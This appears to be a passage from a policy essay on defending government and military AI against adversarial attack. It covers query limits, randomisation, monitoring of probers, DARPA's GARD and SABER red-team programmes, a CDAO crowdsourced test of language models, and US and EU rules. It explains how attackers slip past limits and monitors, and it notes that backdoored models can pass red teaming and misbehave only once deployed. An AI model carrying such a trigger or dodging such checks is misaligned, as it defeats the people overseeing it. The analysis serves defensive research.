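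Random checks do less to confuse the probing itself. Suppose a cell requires four flights without a flag before it trusts a member, and the airport flags 8% of passengers at random in addition to those who fit its profile. A member who doesn't fit the profile would still pass the cell's test 72% of the time. The cell would reject some suitable members but would seldom be wrong about those who passed. Hiding the flags, as Chakrabarti and Strauss advised, would deny the cell this information altogether.

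An agency could also randomise the system, for instance by running each item through one of three models chosen at random. An adversary whose input fools only one of them would succeed a third of the time. If the adversary could retry without penalty, three tries would raise the chance of at least one success to about 70%, so randomising works best where a failed attempt has consequences.

How much a query limit slows an attacker depends on the method of attack. Suppose a service allows each account 100 queries a day. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries to copy a small model that returned precise scores, less than a day's allowance. When the model returned only labels, they needed about 2,050, or three weeks' worth. The Boundary Attack's 1.2 million queries for one image would take almost 33 years. But someone with 1,000 accounts could send them in 12 days, so a service that limits queries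 per account also needs to check who is opening accounts.

Withholding scores is one of the few restrictions supported by experimental evidence, but neither it nor a query limit affects an adversary who practises on another copy of the model.

Monitoring could catch adversaries who do query the real system. Searching for the edge of a blind spot tends to produce long runs of nearly identical inputs, which few ordinary users would send. But probers are rare, so most alerts may be false. Suppose 100,000 people use a service and five of them are probing it. A monitor that detects every prober and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest users will produce about 105 alerts, 100 of them false. Investigators could check 105 accounts, but automatically banning every flagged account would mostly punish innocent people.

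A record of suspicious queries is useful even if nobody identifies the sender, because it shows which weakness someone is looking for. The developer can test that part of the system first. Monitoring is of little use against a driver who waits for snow or a passenger who takes a few ordinary flights, since neither does anything unusual.

### What American defence testing has produced

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, took an open approach to its first large programme on attacks against AI, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). DARPA (2021) announced that GARD's researchers had released their testing tools to the public. These included Armory, a virtual testbed in which developers can run known attacks against their defences under repeatable conditions, and a set of images for studying printed patches. Google contributed a collection of defences that researchers already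 knew how to break, so that others could practise finding faults.

Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, compared this policy to cryptography, which improved because its researchers let anyone attack their work. The comparison suits the testing of general methods, which GARD opened up, but it suits a deployed model less well. A good cipher stays secure when its design is public because its security depends on a secret key, which a user can change at once if it leaks. A detector has no such key, so its operators have to retrain it instead.

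The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal year 2024, when it was due to end. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), DARPA official Matt Turek said GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and given some of its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). He gave no figures for how well these defences protect any system in use. Nasr and colleagues showed with language models that developers' confidence in their own defences is weak evidence that they work.

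DARPA's newer programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), tests whole machines. It aims to build an exemplary red team, a group authorised to play the adversary, for AI on the battlefield. DARPA's *SABER* justifies this by noting that nobody has practically demonstrated the known attacks in operational settings, so the risks "remain largely unknown". Sceptics can reasonably cite the lack of demonstrations, but it does not prove that the systems are safe while the risks are still largely unknown.

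DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a 24-month plan with a series of realistic exercises. The team first attacks self-driving ground vehicles and then drones, according to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, told the magazine that earlier research had concentrated too much on the model. An adversary could also attack the sensors, the data links or the surroundings.

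DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) tells prospective contractors that the red team will have to deal with several sensors. RAND expected this to make attacks much harder but did not test it. DARPA also plans to give the red team different amounts of information about the system, so the exercises could measure how much protection secrecy provides. Secrecy provided little in RAND's experiment on small pictures, and a similar result on a real vehicle would be a strong argument against relying on it.

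No results from the exercises appear to be public as of October 2026, and the work is still at a fairly early stage. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported in February that BAE Systems had received a $3.9 million contract. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks, so its part should run into 2028. SABER also covers vehicles and drones that steer themselves, and its findings may not apply to a system that ranks targets or summarises reports for an analyst.

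In a separate CDAO pilot on military medicine, more than 200 people, including clinicians and health analysts, looked for flaws in three popular language models that were summarising medical notes or giving medical advice. They produced over 800 findings of "potential vulnerabilities and biases", according to OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*. MeriTalk left out the word "potential" and reported that the pilot had identified more than 800 vulnerabilities.

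That is about four findings per participant, though the total doesn't show how many were serious, duplicated or repaired. The pilot is reasonable evidence that a crowd of knowledgeable users can find a lot to report, much as paid workers did in *Beat the Machine*. Determining whether the models became any safer would require the same kind of test after the repairs. A CDAO spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2025) that the pilot complemented efforts to speed up the department's adoption of generative AI. An office with that goal may be less eager to publish results that would slow adoption.

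### Advice and binding law

Governments have mostly issued advice on this subject. The 2025 taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives developers a common vocabulary for attacks and defences, but following it is voluntary. So is following the guidance on AI data security that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its international partners published in May 2025. According to ExecutiveGov, that guidance is for federal agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and private companies, and recommends checking the quality and origin of data. These checks address data poisoning but would do little against an adversary who exploits a weakness in a model trained on clean data.

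The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is a policy plan, so it binds contractors only once agencies turn it into orders, regulations or contract terms. ExecutiveGov also writes that the plan "mandates" secure and resilient AI for national security uses, which is too strong.

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to write rules for AI. Section 1533, cited by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, requires a team drawn from across the department to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. Section 1513 directs the department to write security requirements for the AI it buys, covering threats such as data poisoning and tampering. How much protection these rules bring depends on what they require and on whether anyone tests for compliance.

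Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their outputs by exploiting weaknesses. It mentions data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model err. The high-risk category includes many systems used in policing, border control and the courts. The act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so Article 15 could apply to an assistant that helps a judge analyse filings but not to a European army's version of Maven.

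Article 15 also doesn't apply to these systems yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments that took effect in July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as border control, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of security without giving a number, so how demanding it is will depend largely on technical standards.

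| Measure | Position in October 2026 | Legal force | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GARD | Tools released; programme due to end in 2024 | None | Officials' claims, without figures |
| SABER | Contracts under way | None | No exercise results yet |
| CDAO medical pilot | Finished | None | Over 800 potential flaws, no figures on repairs |
| NIST taxonomy | Published | Voluntary | No measured effect on attacks |
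| Data security guidance | Published | Voluntary | No measured effect on attacks |
| Defence authorisation act | In force | Binds the Pentagon | Too early to judge |
| Article 15 | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Will bind developers of high-risk systems | None possible yet |

A lack of published results doesn't show that a measure has failed, particularly in defence, where agencies may keep successful tests secret. But outsiders then have to rely on the agencies' claims that the measure works, which is the problem Cofone and Strandburg describe.

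### Proposals for systems that recommend targets

Rosen and Anderson-Samways, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research organisation, argue that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, has a large gap because it doesn't cover systems that only recommend targets to a person. They want the directive to make a named individual accountable for each engagement in which AI helped choose the target. They also want operators to review every recommended target carefully at each stage.

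Accountability would give commanders a reason to ask about blind spots before relying on a system. The review requirement is harder to meet. If a system produces 5,000 targets a day, as GZERO Media reported of Maven, and a careful review takes five minutes, each stage of review would need about 52 people working eight-hour shifts. The Pentagon could staff that, but reviewers would see only the targets the system produced, not the enemies it failed to detect.

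Their other proposals go further than existing programmes. They call for more funding for testing now, before the section 1533 framework is ready, and for automated tools to find and repair weaknesses. They also propose realistic simulated "military ranges" to show how decision-support systems behave under pressure, which SABER's vehicle exercises may not show. They acknowledge that testing has limits, since research suggests that a model with a planted trigger can behave normally even under red teaming and misbehave only once deployed.

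Proposed purchasing standards would require AI systems to resist manipulation, and possibly to produce readable records of a model's reasoning. These records could help an analyst trace a false claim to a planted web page, but they would not help with a vehicle the model never noticed, because they would contain no reasoning about it.

One suggestion is that suppliers might also have to declare any limits on how far people can interpret a system. The Pentagon could extend this requirement to known blind spots by having suppliers privately report the conditions that cause unusually many errors. Commanders could then send a second kind of sensor to places where the first does badly, and the enemy would learn nothing from the report unless it leaked.
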